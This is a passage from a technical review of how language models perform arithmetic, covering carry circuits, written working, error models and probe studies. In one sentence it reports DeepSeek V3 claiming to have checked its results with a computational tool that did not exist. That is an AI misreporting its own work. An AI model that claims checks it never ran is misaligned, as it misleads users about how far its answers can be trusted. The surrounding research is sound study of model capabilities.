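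With this format, a six-layer network of 117 million parameters learned addition, multiplication and division almost perfectly after training on 30 million problems for each. It produced the whole answer in a single forward pass, even with numbers as long as those on which much larger models had failed. The larger models' failures on long products therefore can't be due simply to too few layers or parameters. BitTokens were less successful at averaging lists of numbers, where formats that write several tokens did better. Kreitner and colleagues attribute that advantage to the extra forward passes.

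Neither format explains the gains in the first table, because both teams trained small networks from scratch and left the use of their formats in large language models to future work. Ni points out that such changes are hard to make after a model's initial training. The number embeddings that models learn do not explain the gains either, since even the smallest GPT-2 that Fu and colleagues probed encodes remainders almost perfectly.

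### A better bag or a new algorithm?

No published circuit study seems to cover a large language model that multiplies four-digit numbers accurately after ordinary training. Baeumel and colleagues examined models with up to 70 billion parameters, but only on addition and subtraction. Bai and colleagues traced a small network trained on written steps that were gradually removed.

Other studies examine models trained specifically on arithmetic. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) divides multiplication into subtasks such as making a carry, and finds that transformers learn the digits of the answer semi-independently. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) examines a small transformer that learned four-digit products with a space before each digit of the answer. The network uses these spaces to represent the incoming carry.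 The paper suggests that large pretrained models may lack such a representation because their training data never required them to handle carries systematically.

If so, heavier training on arithmetic could have led newer models to a different method. They might store partial products and combine them by column, as Bai and colleagues' network does. Or they might still use a bag of heuristics, but with more rules, more precise rules, or a better balance between them. Nikankin and colleagues attributed many of Llama3-8B's mistakes to weak support for the right answer, which more training could correct without changing the method.

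High accuracy on four-digit products is compatible with both possibilities. Qwen3.5's weights are public, so researchers could look for partial products and running sums inside the model, then alter them to see whether the answer changes.

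## What does written working add?

Written working lets a model do long multiplication in small steps. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* gives 5847 × 2 as an example. The model writes 7 × 2 = 14, puts down the 4 and notes a carry of 1. It then writes 4 × 2 = 8, adds the carry and puts down 9. For 8 × 2 = 16, it puts down 6 and carries 1 again. Finally, 5 × 2 + 1 = 11 completes the row, 11694.

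A product of two four-digit numbers takes four such rows. For 5847 × 3692, they are:

| Row | Result | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5847 × 2 | 11,694 | 11,694 |
| 5847 × 90 | 526,230 | 537,924 |
| 5847 × 600 | 3,508,200 | 4,046,124 |
| 5847 × 3000 | 17,541,000 | 21,587,124 |

The rows contain 16 single-digit products and 12 additions of a carry, three in each row. Each new row overlaps the running total in four columns, so adding the rows one at a time takes another 12 small additions. None of these 40 steps can produce a number above 89, which is 9 × 9 plus a carry of 8.

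Heuristic neurons, lookup features and Fourier circles all handle numbers of this size. A circuit that works only for small numbers can therefore fill in each entry of a general written algorithm, as long as the model writes the steps in the right order and picks the right digits for each one.

### How errors add up

If each of $N$ steps is independently right with probability $r$, the whole answer is right with probability $r^N$, as with the close carries in long addition. With 40 steps, 99% reliability per step gives 67% overall, and 99.9% gives 96%. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) uses the same formula to explain why accuracy falls on longer products.

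For two $n$-digit numbers, the schoolbook method takes up to $3n^2 - 2n$ steps, counted as above. The table shows how quickly the required reliability rises.

| Digits in each operand | Steps | 99% per step | 99.9% per step | 99.99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 67% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 176 | 17% | 84% | 98% |
| 15 | 645 | 0.2% | 52% | 94% |

Written working therefore does little for a model that is only fairly good at small sums. GPT-J, which is 80.5% accurate on additions below 100, would complete 40 steps without error about once in 6,000 attempts. Llama3.1-8B, at 98.0%, would succeed 45% of the time. Both estimates are probably too low, since most of the 40 steps are easier than an average two-digit addition, but they show why the same method can fail in one model and work in another.

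Splitting a step into smaller ones helps only if the smaller steps are much more reliable than the original. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* has the model write out about seven operations for each digit, or 112 for the four rows before any of them are added. If the model got each operation right 99% of the time, it would get all four rows right in only 32% of attempts.

Real errors are not independent, either. A model whose only error is always getting 7 × 8 wrong will miss every product that needs 7 × 8 and get the rest right. When errors cluster like this, the model gets more answers entirely right than the formula predicts from the same average error rate.

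Checking can greatly improve accuracy. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 1% of steps, but checks every step, notices nine out of ten of its mistakes, and redoes those steps. Its error rate per step falls to about 0.1%, which raises its accuracy over 40 steps from 67% to 96%.

A check on the final answer can do almost as well. One old method is to add up a number's digits, repeating until only one digit is left. This gives 6 for 5847 and 2 for 3692. Multiplying 6 by 2 gives 12, which reduces to 3, and the correct product, 21,587,124, also reduces to 3. If errors are spread evenly over the possible remainders after division by 9, a wrong answer passes this test about one time in nine. A model that started again after every failed test would be right in the end about 95% of the time.

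These gains depend on the second attempt being independent of the first. A model that reliably writes 7 × 8 = 54 will repeat the error on a second attempt. A model can also describe a check that never took place. In an informal test, *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), DeepSeek V3 wrote that it had double-checked its results with a "reliable computational tool" that did not exist.

### Why writing helps a network of fixed depth

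A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence. Suppose a 32-layer model works out a carry at layer 20. Later positions can read that carry only from layer 21 onwards, which leaves 12 layers to use it. If the model writes the carry down as a token, the next pass can use it from the first layer, so all 32 layers are available. Over 200 written tokens, a chain of dependent operations can run through as many as 6,400 layers.

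*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the benefit of written working depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input. If it grows only with the logarithm of the length, transformers gain very little. If it grows in proportion to the length, they can solve some problems that a fixed number of layers probably can't solve alone. If it can grow polynomially, meaning as any fixed power of the length, a slightly modified transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

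These theorems matter more for nested arithmetic than for long multiplication, which a fixed number of layers can handle in theory. In practice, written steps give the network much easier functions to learn.

In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) found that that benefit disappears if the layout still contains a hard step. Kasliwal trained networks with about 10.6 million parameters, not counting embeddings, to write their steps for operands of up to three digits. With enough training, the networks got all the additions and subtractions in a small test right, but never more than 8% of the multiplications. They wrote the single-digit products and the zeros correctly but failed at the next step, where the layout required them to add as many as nine numbers at once, without running totals.

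For division, Kasliwal changed the written layout so that the networks worked through the dividend digit by digit instead of guessing large multiples of the divisor. This change and training in stages, from easy tasks to hard ones, together raised accuracy from 4.0% to 86.7%. Accuracy was still zero on four-digit operands, which the training had not included, so learning to write the steps of a general algorithm did not teach these networks to apply it to longer numbers.

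In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked seven larger models to work step by step through sums of single-digit products, such as 6 × 7 + 5 × 3 + 8 × 4. All seven got every sum right with up to 12 products and every sum wrong with 30. The researchers concluded that the transformer architecture sets a hard limit on how many results a model can hold at once. But a model that writes a running total needs to hold only one result at a time, so the failure may come from how these models laid out their work.

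### Test results from 2024 to 2026

Few tests of written multiplication report both whether the models reasoned first and whether they had tools, so their results are hard to compare. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024), Yuntian Deng, who had led the work on gradually removing written steps, said that OpenAI's GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit multiplication, while its o1 model struggled mainly beyond nine digits. Deng did not mention tools, but o1 reasons before it replies, whereas GPT-4o can only write steps in the reply itself.

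Deng pointed out that a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily go on to ten digits, while a language model trained on up to nine digits typically cannot. A small drop in accuracy from nine digits to ten would not be evidence of this failure, because even a student who gets each step right 99.9% of the time would drop from 80% to 76%.

In April 2026, Patil and colleagues tested seven models on multiplication with a prompt that required written steps. They reported that GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku got every product right up to eight digits, but that none of the seven got any right at 15 digits. They call their stronger models frontier models, although none was among the leading models by then. Their description of the test does not mention tools.

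The eight-digit result is less impressive than it looks, because Patil and colleagues accepted any answer within 0.5% of the right one. A model could pass by getting the number of digits and roughly the first three digits right. This probably explains how GPT-4o Mini could do so well when the larger GPT-4o had struggled with four digits. The failure at 15 digits is more striking, because the models did not get even the approximate size of the answer right, though adding or dropping a single digit would be enough to cause that. Some of the paper's percentages, such as 17%, are impossible with the 50 problems per level that it reports.

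Balter and colleagues required exact answers in a test from the same month. They gave models the same multiplications as digits, number words, images and audio, and measured difficulty as

$$C = \text{total digits} \times \text{non-zero digits}$$

counted over both operands. Two four-digit numbers without zeros have eight digits, all of them non-zero, so $C$ = 64. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's results. The table gives the difficulty at which accuracy on ordinary digits falls to 50%, and the accuracy that the same curve predicts at $C$ = 64.

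| Model | $C$ at 50% accuracy | Predicted accuracy on four-digit products |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51 | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 | 72% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is missing from the table because it made no mistakes up to $C$ = 100, the level of two five-digit numbers without zeros. In a further test, its accuracy began to fall only at about $C$ = 360, the level of 1632178320 × 5683473970. To get 98% of nine-digit products right by the schoolbook method, a model can make only about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

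The researchers do not describe their models' reasoning settings or tools, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost certainly working through the problems at length. It wrote at least ten times as much as the other models and took over an hour for each form of input, while they took minutes. The others may have written very little, since Qwen3-VL-235B's predicted 72% is close to the direct-answer score of its text-only relative, Qwen3-235B. If so, much of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reflects how much they wrote rather than how well their circuits calculate.

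*LLM Mental Math* is useful only as an illustration, since it has seven fixed problems and does not report reasoning or tool settings. In May 2025, no model passed the hardest problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, but the scoring program had rounded the expected answer and would have marked a correct reply wrong. In June 2026, with the expected answer corrected, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 solved all seven problems in all five attempts. The answer to the hardest problem may also have been in their training data, since both operands are well-known digit sequences.

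### Before and after reinforcement learning

Developers usually train models to reason after the initial training on text. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied this stage in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers published a copy of the model after each step. The first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate example answers. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it to favour better answers over worse ones. The third, reinforcement learning, rewards it for answers that a program verifies as correct.

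Dalton gave each version 384 additions of two-, four- and six-digit numbers, once asking for only the answer and once asking for written steps. The steps appeared in the visible reply, and the set-up included no tools.

| Version | Problems counted | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 383 | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| After DPO | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% |

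Only the last version gained significantly from written working. But Dalton counted a problem only if both replies finished within 2,048 tokens, and the last version often failed to stop. It finished both replies for just 63 of the 128 six-digit problems, so its scores come from an easier set. On 290 problems that both it and the SFT version finished, written working added 6.2 points to its score and 2.4 to the SFT version's. That difference could be due to chance.

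A second experiment tested writing the steps separately from using them. Dalton gave one version the working that another had written and asked for the answer. On 77 problems, all three versions did better with working from the last version than from either earlier one, and which version read the working made little difference.

This could mean that the last version explains its steps more usefully, or that its working contains the right answer more often. A smaller comparison on 100 two- and four-digit sums points towards the second explanation. The SFT version's working led to the right answer on 90 problems, and the last version's on 97. Readers scored 89% and 91% with the SFT version's working and 96% and 95% with the last version's, always within two points of the accuracy of the working they read.

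On these easy sums, both versions did better with no working, scoring 99% and 98%. In ten cases, the SFT version's working was wrong although both versions could answer correctly without it. Given this working, the SFT version repeated the wrong answer all ten times. The last version repeated it seven times and answered correctly the other three times, which may be a small sign of better checking.

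Dalton got a similar result by interrupting the models' working and asking for the answer. The models could often answer correctly before writing any steps, but their accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. A half-finished calculation apparently makes a model more likely to answer with an intermediate number.

#### Carries inside the model

To see whether the internal calculation had also changed, Dalton trained probes to detect carries in the SFT version and the last version. At the end of the prompt, the probes detected the carry into a column with 71.1% accuracy in the SFT version and 73.8% in the last version, compared with 57.3% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the working, they did little better than this baseline in either version. These probes are much less accurate than Yan's nearly perfect ones for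 Llama3-8B, but they were trained on fewer than 200 problems, and their accuracy is averaged over all layers.

Dalton then tried to control the carries. A successful change had to alter one digit and nothing else. In 46 + 32 = 78, for example, adding a carry into the tens should give 88. None of three methods achieved this reliably:

- Shifting the model's activity along the direction that the probe had found had no more effect than shifting it in random directions.
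- Distributed alignment search, which learns which part of the activity to swap between two problems, produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the SFT version and 12.5% for the last version. The part it selected took up about half of the residual stream.
- Activation patching just before the model calculated a column never produced the predicted answer in 64 pairs of problems.

The models may spread carries over many layers and tokens, or the interventions may have been in the wrong places. Baeumel and colleagues had found a similar problem in Llama3-8B, where patching the neurons for the ones digit did not also transfer the carry.

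Blocking access to the written carry worked better. When Dalton stopped the last version of the model from attending to a line that used a carry, the digit changed about as often as when Dalton blocked a random line. Blocking both that line and the one before it, where the model had worked out the carry, changed the digit more often than blocking a random pair of lines. The model can evidently recover a carry from either line. The comparison covers only 51 problems, and blocking the two lines also disturbed other digits, so the effect was not limited to the carry.

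### New circuits or better use?

Dalton suggests that later training mainly improved how the model uses abilities it already had. This fits the argument of Venhoff and colleagues in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has. In Dalton's summary, they provide strong evidence that base models, which have had only the initial training on text, often contain many of the same mechanisms as reasoning models, and they show that researchers can activate such reasoning in a base model.

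The direct answers may be the best support for this view in Dalton's data. On the 290 shared problems, accuracy without working barely changed between SFT and reinforcement learning, from 86.6% to 86.9%, while accuracy with working rose from 89.0% to 93.1%. If training had built a better addition circuit, direct answers would probably have improved too.

The probes add less evidence, because two different circuits could make carries equally easy to detect. The interventions failed in both versions of the model, so nobody knows which circuit either version uses. The model was also trained with DPO between the two versions that Dalton probed, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The results cover only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and mostly addition.

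Training can also make a model use its abilities less well. Balter and colleagues trained small add-ons for two Qwen models on about 1,000 worked examples of a single multiplication method, such as column multiplication or rounding and then correcting. In 432 comparisons per model, the add-ons fixed one wrong answer and spoiled 113 right ones for one model, and fixed four and spoiled 117 for the other. Even an add-on that taught only the general format of written reasoning spoiled far more answers than it fixed. Training left the base models' weights unchanged, so the drop in accuracy does not show that the models lacked the ability to do the arithmetic.

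GPT-5.5 is far better than GPT-5.2 at multiplying four-digit numbers without written steps, so better use of those steps cannot explain every recent improvement. Its internal calculation must have improved too.

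## Do the errors fit the mechanisms?

An account of how a model calculates should also help explain its mistakes. If a model finds the right last digit but misjudges the size of a sum, its answer will be off by a multiple of 10. If it misses a carry, one digit will be too small by 1. Nikankin and colleagues traced many of Llama3-8B's errors to weak support for the right answer, but they did not predict which wrong answer the model would give. Other researchers have studied the wrong answers, mostly in long sums.

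### Mistakes in long sums

Bie and colleagues gave each model 100 addition problems for every length from 1 to 100 digits. Most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Two types of error accounted for most of these mistakes.

One type of error is misalignment, in which the model adds digits from different places. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the result of a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

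The other type is a wrong carry from a column that totals 9 or 10 (a close carry), such as answering 302 instead of 402 for 147 + 255. The test uses only the first wrong digit. If models chose that digit at random, only about 2% of mistakes would qualify.

| Model | Digits per token | Mistakes that fit either type |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% |
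| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also wrote answers that were far too long, occasionally by thousands of digits.

The misalignments are related to how the models split numbers into tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which use single-digit tokens, usually shifted it by one place. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three; at other lengths, its last token holds only one or two digits. But uneven tokens cannot be the main cause of misalignment, because the models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall.

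Bie and colleagues do not report the models' reasoning settings, so some of these mistakes may come from hidden written working. Errors at close carries do occur in written working. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) lists four types of error found by manual inspection in small models trained to write out four-digit multiplications. One is mistaking a column total of 9 for 10, or the reverse.

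### Does each carry fail independently?

Bie and colleagues assumed that a model gets each close carry wrong independently, with the same probability $p$. To test this, they selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and chose $p$ to match each model's error rate. They then checked where the first carry error occurred. If $p$ is 2%, the first error should fall on the first close carry in 2% of sums and on the fifteenth in 1.5%, because the model must first get the other 14 right.

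The observed positions often matched this pattern, most closely for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer errors than expected at the last close carry, and GPT-5 made too few carry errors for a useful comparison.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) on eight repetitive tasks, including addition and multiplication. They report that a formula with independent errors fits their results poorly. They propose that attention is slightly imprecise, so irrelevant tokens add a little error at each step. In their account, these errors build up over a long problem, and the model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold.

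Their formula has two adjustable numbers: $r$, which measures the noise, and $q$, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When $q = 2$, the accuracy on a problem of length $c$ is

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

The accuracy curve from Raju and Netrapalli's formula stays near 100% for longer than the independent-error curve and then falls faster. If both curves give 50% at 50 digits, the formula gives 94% at 25 digits and 16% at 100, compared with 71% and 25% for independent errors.

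The two results can be compatible. Bie and colleagues kept the number of close carries fixed, so they tested whether errors are spread evenly within sums of similar length. They did not test whether $p$ is the same for 20-digit and 100-digit numbers. If $p$ rises with length, errors could be independent within each sum while accuracy still falls along a curve like Raju and Netrapalli's.

Raju and Netrapalli's formula fitted most of the tasks well, but a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many gradual declines, so the formula's one complete failure is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition was too erratic for the formula, but the formula fitted when the prompt told the model to split the numbers into lists of digits and follow a fixed procedure. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that without these instructions the model uses different methods for numbers of different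 lengths. Misaligned digits are another possible explanation, since they were this model's most common error in Bie and colleagues' tests, and lists of digits may make it easier to keep the places in order.

Another of their experiments suggests that models lose track of digits' places. When prompted to rewrite the numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

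### A carry near the boundary

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of language models to find the source of carry errors, and proposes the noisy quantisation model. On this account, a network first makes a continuous estimate of how much the lower digits contribute to a column, then rounds it down to a whole carry. A small error in the estimate changes the carry only when the estimate is close to a whole number.

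One of their examples is

651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401.

The correct sum is 1,315,288,899,060, but the language model answered 1,315,289,000,060. The first wrong digit is in the millions column, where 7 + 9 + 2 = 18, so the model should write 8 unless a 1 is carried from the lower digits. The last six digits of the three numbers add up to 899,060, or 0.899 of a million, so there is no carry. The model wrote 9, as if it had estimated that sum to be at least a million. It then wrote 000,060, which fits a total of 1,000,060 for the lower digits.

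Wen and colleagues call the exact value, 0.899 in this case, the carry potential $\Phi$. If $r_j$ is the sum of the digits $j$ columns to the right, then

$$\Phi = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_j}{10^j}$$

and the true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. They assume that the network's estimate differs from $\Phi$ by normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$, the probability of a wrong carry is

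$$P = Q\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies more than $z$ standard deviations above its average. The first term covers missed carries and the second covers carries that should not be there.

Their main test used 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers. Qwen3-4B had to give its answer directly after the equals sign. The researchers stopped the model at its first wrong digit to keep one mistake from causing others. Errors clustered where $\Phi$ was close to a whole number and were rare where it was halfway between two. The formula fitted this pattern fairly well ($R^2$ = 0.80) with $\sigma$ at about 0.05. With five numbers to add, $\sigma$ rose to about 0.25. The table shows how much difference that makes according to the formula.

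| Carry potential | Wrong carry, three numbers | Wrong carry, five numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | almost never | 5% |
| 0.80 | almost never | 21% |
| 0.90 | 2% | 34% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 42% |
| 0.99 | 42% | 48% |

The researchers found similar patterns in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B. They fitted the curve only to errors in which a digit was off by one, but these made up 93% of the mistakes in a sample from one digit position.

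The clustering alone does not prove that noise causes the errors. A model that used only one column to the right would also be error-prone when $\Phi$ was near a whole number. Wen and colleagues provide better evidence for a continuous estimate with interventions that shifted the last layer's activity along a direction separating smaller carries from larger ones. In their examples, a small shift changed answers that were only just wrong, while answers far from a boundary needed a larger shift.

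The researchers also trained probes to read the column sum and the carry potential, and used them to correct the model's digits. In one comparison, this method got 86.7% of digits right. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when they supplied the true carry, but only to 90.5% when they supplied the true column sum, so the carry estimate seems to be the weaker part.

This fits the earlier accounts of addition well. The long waves in GPT-2-XL and the rough-size path in Claude 3.5 Haiku also produce estimates that other parts of the model make exact. But Wen and colleagues mainly studied the last layer and did not trace the circuit that produces the estimate.

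### Wrong digits in products

Long multiplication also involves carries, so in *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested whether the same model explains errors in products. They gave five small language models 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit to three digits by four, and asked for direct answers. The set included every product of two one- or two-digit numbers.

The noisy quantisation model did not fit Qwen3.5-2B's error rates on products of two-digit numbers. The best fit had an $R^2$ of –1.74, so it predicted them worse than a flat line would. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the partial products make the errors harder to separate. Carries are also much larger than in addition, reaching 17 in 99 × 99. Qwen3.5-2B still tended to get the approximate size of the product right, with wrong answers off by 1.1% on average.

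Of the 3,542 tens digits that Qwen3.5-2B got wrong, 92.7% had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit. Wrong digits chosen at random would match 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the correct one.

| Model | Correct products | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
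| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

The effect is absent in the Gemma and Llama models. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these models may be too inaccurate to show it. But Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and 91% of its wrong hundreds digits still had the right parity. Low accuracy alone is therefore not enough to explain the absence. Tokenisation alone isn't either, since Gemma also uses single-digit tokens.

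Bolton and colleagues connect the pattern to Fourier features, arguing that these models represent parity more reliably than the exact digit. While a wave with period 2 shows only whether the ones digit is even, a wave with period 20 could explain the parity of the tens digit. For example, 47 × 68 = 3196, and the wrong answers 3176 and 3136 leave the same remainder as 3196 after division by 20. A model that represented this remainder and the product's approximate size could make such errors. This is only a possible mechanism, since the researchers did not look inside the models.

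Of the wrong digits, 64% were off by one in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column. Carry errors may therefore matter more at the left end of a product, although few of the problems had answers that long.

### Clean waves and right answers

If models calculate with periodic number codes, distorted codes should cause mistakes. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, tested this with a probe that assumes the model represents each number as a combination of sine waves. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe found the correct result much more often when the model then answered correctly. They conclude that the quality of the waves may determine whether the answer is right.

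That comparison is weaker than it looks because the probe tests for the correct result. If a model is about to answer 3176 instead of 3196, it could represent 3176 with clean waves and the probe would still fail.

Štefánik and colleagues also shifted the models' activity towards an artificial pattern that their probes read as the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors, but because the method supplies the right answer, it does not show that cleaner waves alone would help. They also removed layers that seemed to disturb the wave pattern, and accuracy on multiplication and division improved in four of six cases. This is better evidence because removing layers does not push the model towards a particular answer.

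*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, allows a fairer test. It examined the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 before the model did any arithmetic with them. In Llama 3 1B, the paper's probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The model got 17.6% of additions involving one of these numbers wrong, compared with 2.6% of a broader set. Adjusting the four embeddings to fit the common pattern reduced the 17.6% error rate to 13.0%.

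Imperfect embeddings can cause some errors but do not explain most of them. In Llama 3 1B, only 4.6% of addition errors involved a number that the probe misread. Kadlčík and colleagues also found that OLMo 2 32B barely shows the wave pattern in its embeddings, yet got only 0.05% of additions wrong.

### Errors predicted in advance

Bie and colleagues sorted errors that had already occurred, and Bolton and colleagues found the parity pattern in their results. An explanation is more convincing when it identifies hard problems before anyone tests them. Baeumel and colleagues came closest to this. They inferred the one-column lookahead from probes on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, then used it to predict which sums should be hard.

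The test of this hypothesis used five groups of 100 sums. When the tens digits did not add up to 9, Mistral and Gemma both got the first digit right at least 99% of the time. When they did add up to 9, accuracy fell to 77% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma if a carry passed through the tens, and to 71% for Mistral and 86% for Gemma without one. The errors occurred where the hypothesis predicted but were less common than it predicted, since guessing would get only half of these first digits right.

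A noisy estimate could explain the difference. With $\sigma$ = 0.05, the value for Qwen3-4B, the noisy quantisation model gives about 69% for sums with a carry and 76% for those without. These figures are only illustrative, since Mistral and Gemma may have different noise levels. The two hypotheses also make different predictions for individual sums. A model that looks one column ahead should have an even chance of error on both 140 + 250 and 145 + 254. A model that uses a noisy estimate should rarely fail on the first, where the carry potential is 0.90, but often fail on the second, where it is 0.99.

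Baeumel and colleagues had already seen accuracy fall as they added operands, so the decline itself was not a new prediction. But they also predicted that models would get the first digit right 87.8% of the time with four operands, which was specific enough to check. With one worked example in the prompt, Gemma got about 91% right and Mistral about 81%. With eight or more operands, the models did somewhat worse than predicted, possibly because such sums are rare in training data.

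The prediction for Llama 3 is a stronger test, because the hypothesis came from models that split numbers into tokens differently. As predicted, Llama 3's accuracy on the last digit of its first token dropped sharply when a carry started two columns to the right, but not when it started only one column to the right.

In the November 2025 version of their paper, Baeumel and colleagues extended their conclusion to models of different sizes and described the one-column lookahead as an upper limit on performance. Gemma's result with four operands slightly exceeds that limit. The limit also cannot apply to every model. A model that guessed whenever the next column added up to 9 would get fewer than 1% of 100-digit sums right. GPT-5 did far better in Bie and colleagues' tests, though it may have reasoned before answering.

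In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced carries to a few attention heads in the middle layers, each handling carries of a different length. A model with such heads could account for carries that cross several columns, but would still make mistakes when a carry crossed more columns than any head could handle.

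## When does a circuit show what a model cannot do?

Getting from a circuit to an arithmetic ceiling takes several assumptions that the circuit alone does not support. Written out as premises, they are:

1. The circuit accounts for the model's correct answers.
2. The model has no other way to do the task.
3. The circuit cannot handle harder problems.
4. Later models will use the same circuit.
5. Written working will not get round the limit.

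A claim about a limit on only one model's direct answers does not need the premises about later models and written working. The argument that language models in general cannot multiply fails if any of the five premises is false.

### Studying only the successes

Most of the evidence comes from problems that the models had already solved. Nikankin and colleagues used 100 prompts per operation to find each circuit and another 100 to test it, all of which the model had answered correctly. The operands went up to 300, every answer fitted in one token, and the four models had between 6 and 70 billion parameters. Most successful explanations in mechanistic interpretability likewise come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, according to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026).

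Studying only the problems a model answers correctly is a reasonable way to find out how it adds, but a poor basis for claims about its limits. Pythia-6.9B got 4% of subtractions right, so a subtraction circuit found this way describes only what happens in that 4%. In the other 96%, the same neurons may have nearly produced the right answer, or an attention head may have failed to deliver one of the numbers. To show that a model cannot solve certain problems, researchers would have to rule out every method it could use on them, and a circuit shows only that one method works on some other problems.

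Researchers can study a model's failures to learn where it must fail. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) describes a one-layer network that Quirke and Barez analysed. The network adds five-digit numbers but fails on sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry passes through every column.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) give a less complete example from a language model in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*. They studied GPT-NeoX-20B, which adds two numbers well but got at most 12% of three-number problems right. They decoded the model's activity after each attention layer to see which numbers reached the end of the prompt. In 62% of the three-number problems, they found at most one of the numbers, and they suggest that the missing information may explain the failures. However, the method often found only one number in two-number sums too, so it evidently misses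 some of the information the model uses.

### Does the circuit account for the right answers?

The evidence is good for short additions and subtractions, because the circuits preserve nearly all of the model's performance and removing the neurons that match a problem usually makes the model fail.

A circuit that works may still be only one of several possible descriptions of the model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several different circuits can reproduce the same network's behaviour perfectly, and that one circuit can have several valid interpretations. *Certified Circuits* (2026) found that replacing the example prompts with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

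The way researchers remove neurons also affects the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on questions about capital cities. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their activity with values recorded on other capital questions barely changed it. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about a particular city.

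Nikankin and colleagues also set neurons to zero in their removal tests, so part of the damage they measured could come from losing a constant signal. That loss cannot explain all of the damage, because it should hurt all sums about equally, and removing the neurons for one rule hurt the sums that fit the rule more than other sums.

This premise holds for short sums. It is weaker for short products, where the circuit was larger and less faithful, and nobody has shown it for long additions in a language model. Dalton points out that no published arithmetic circuit lets researchers change a digit and get the resulting carry right, although carrying is essential to addition.

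### Is there another mechanism?

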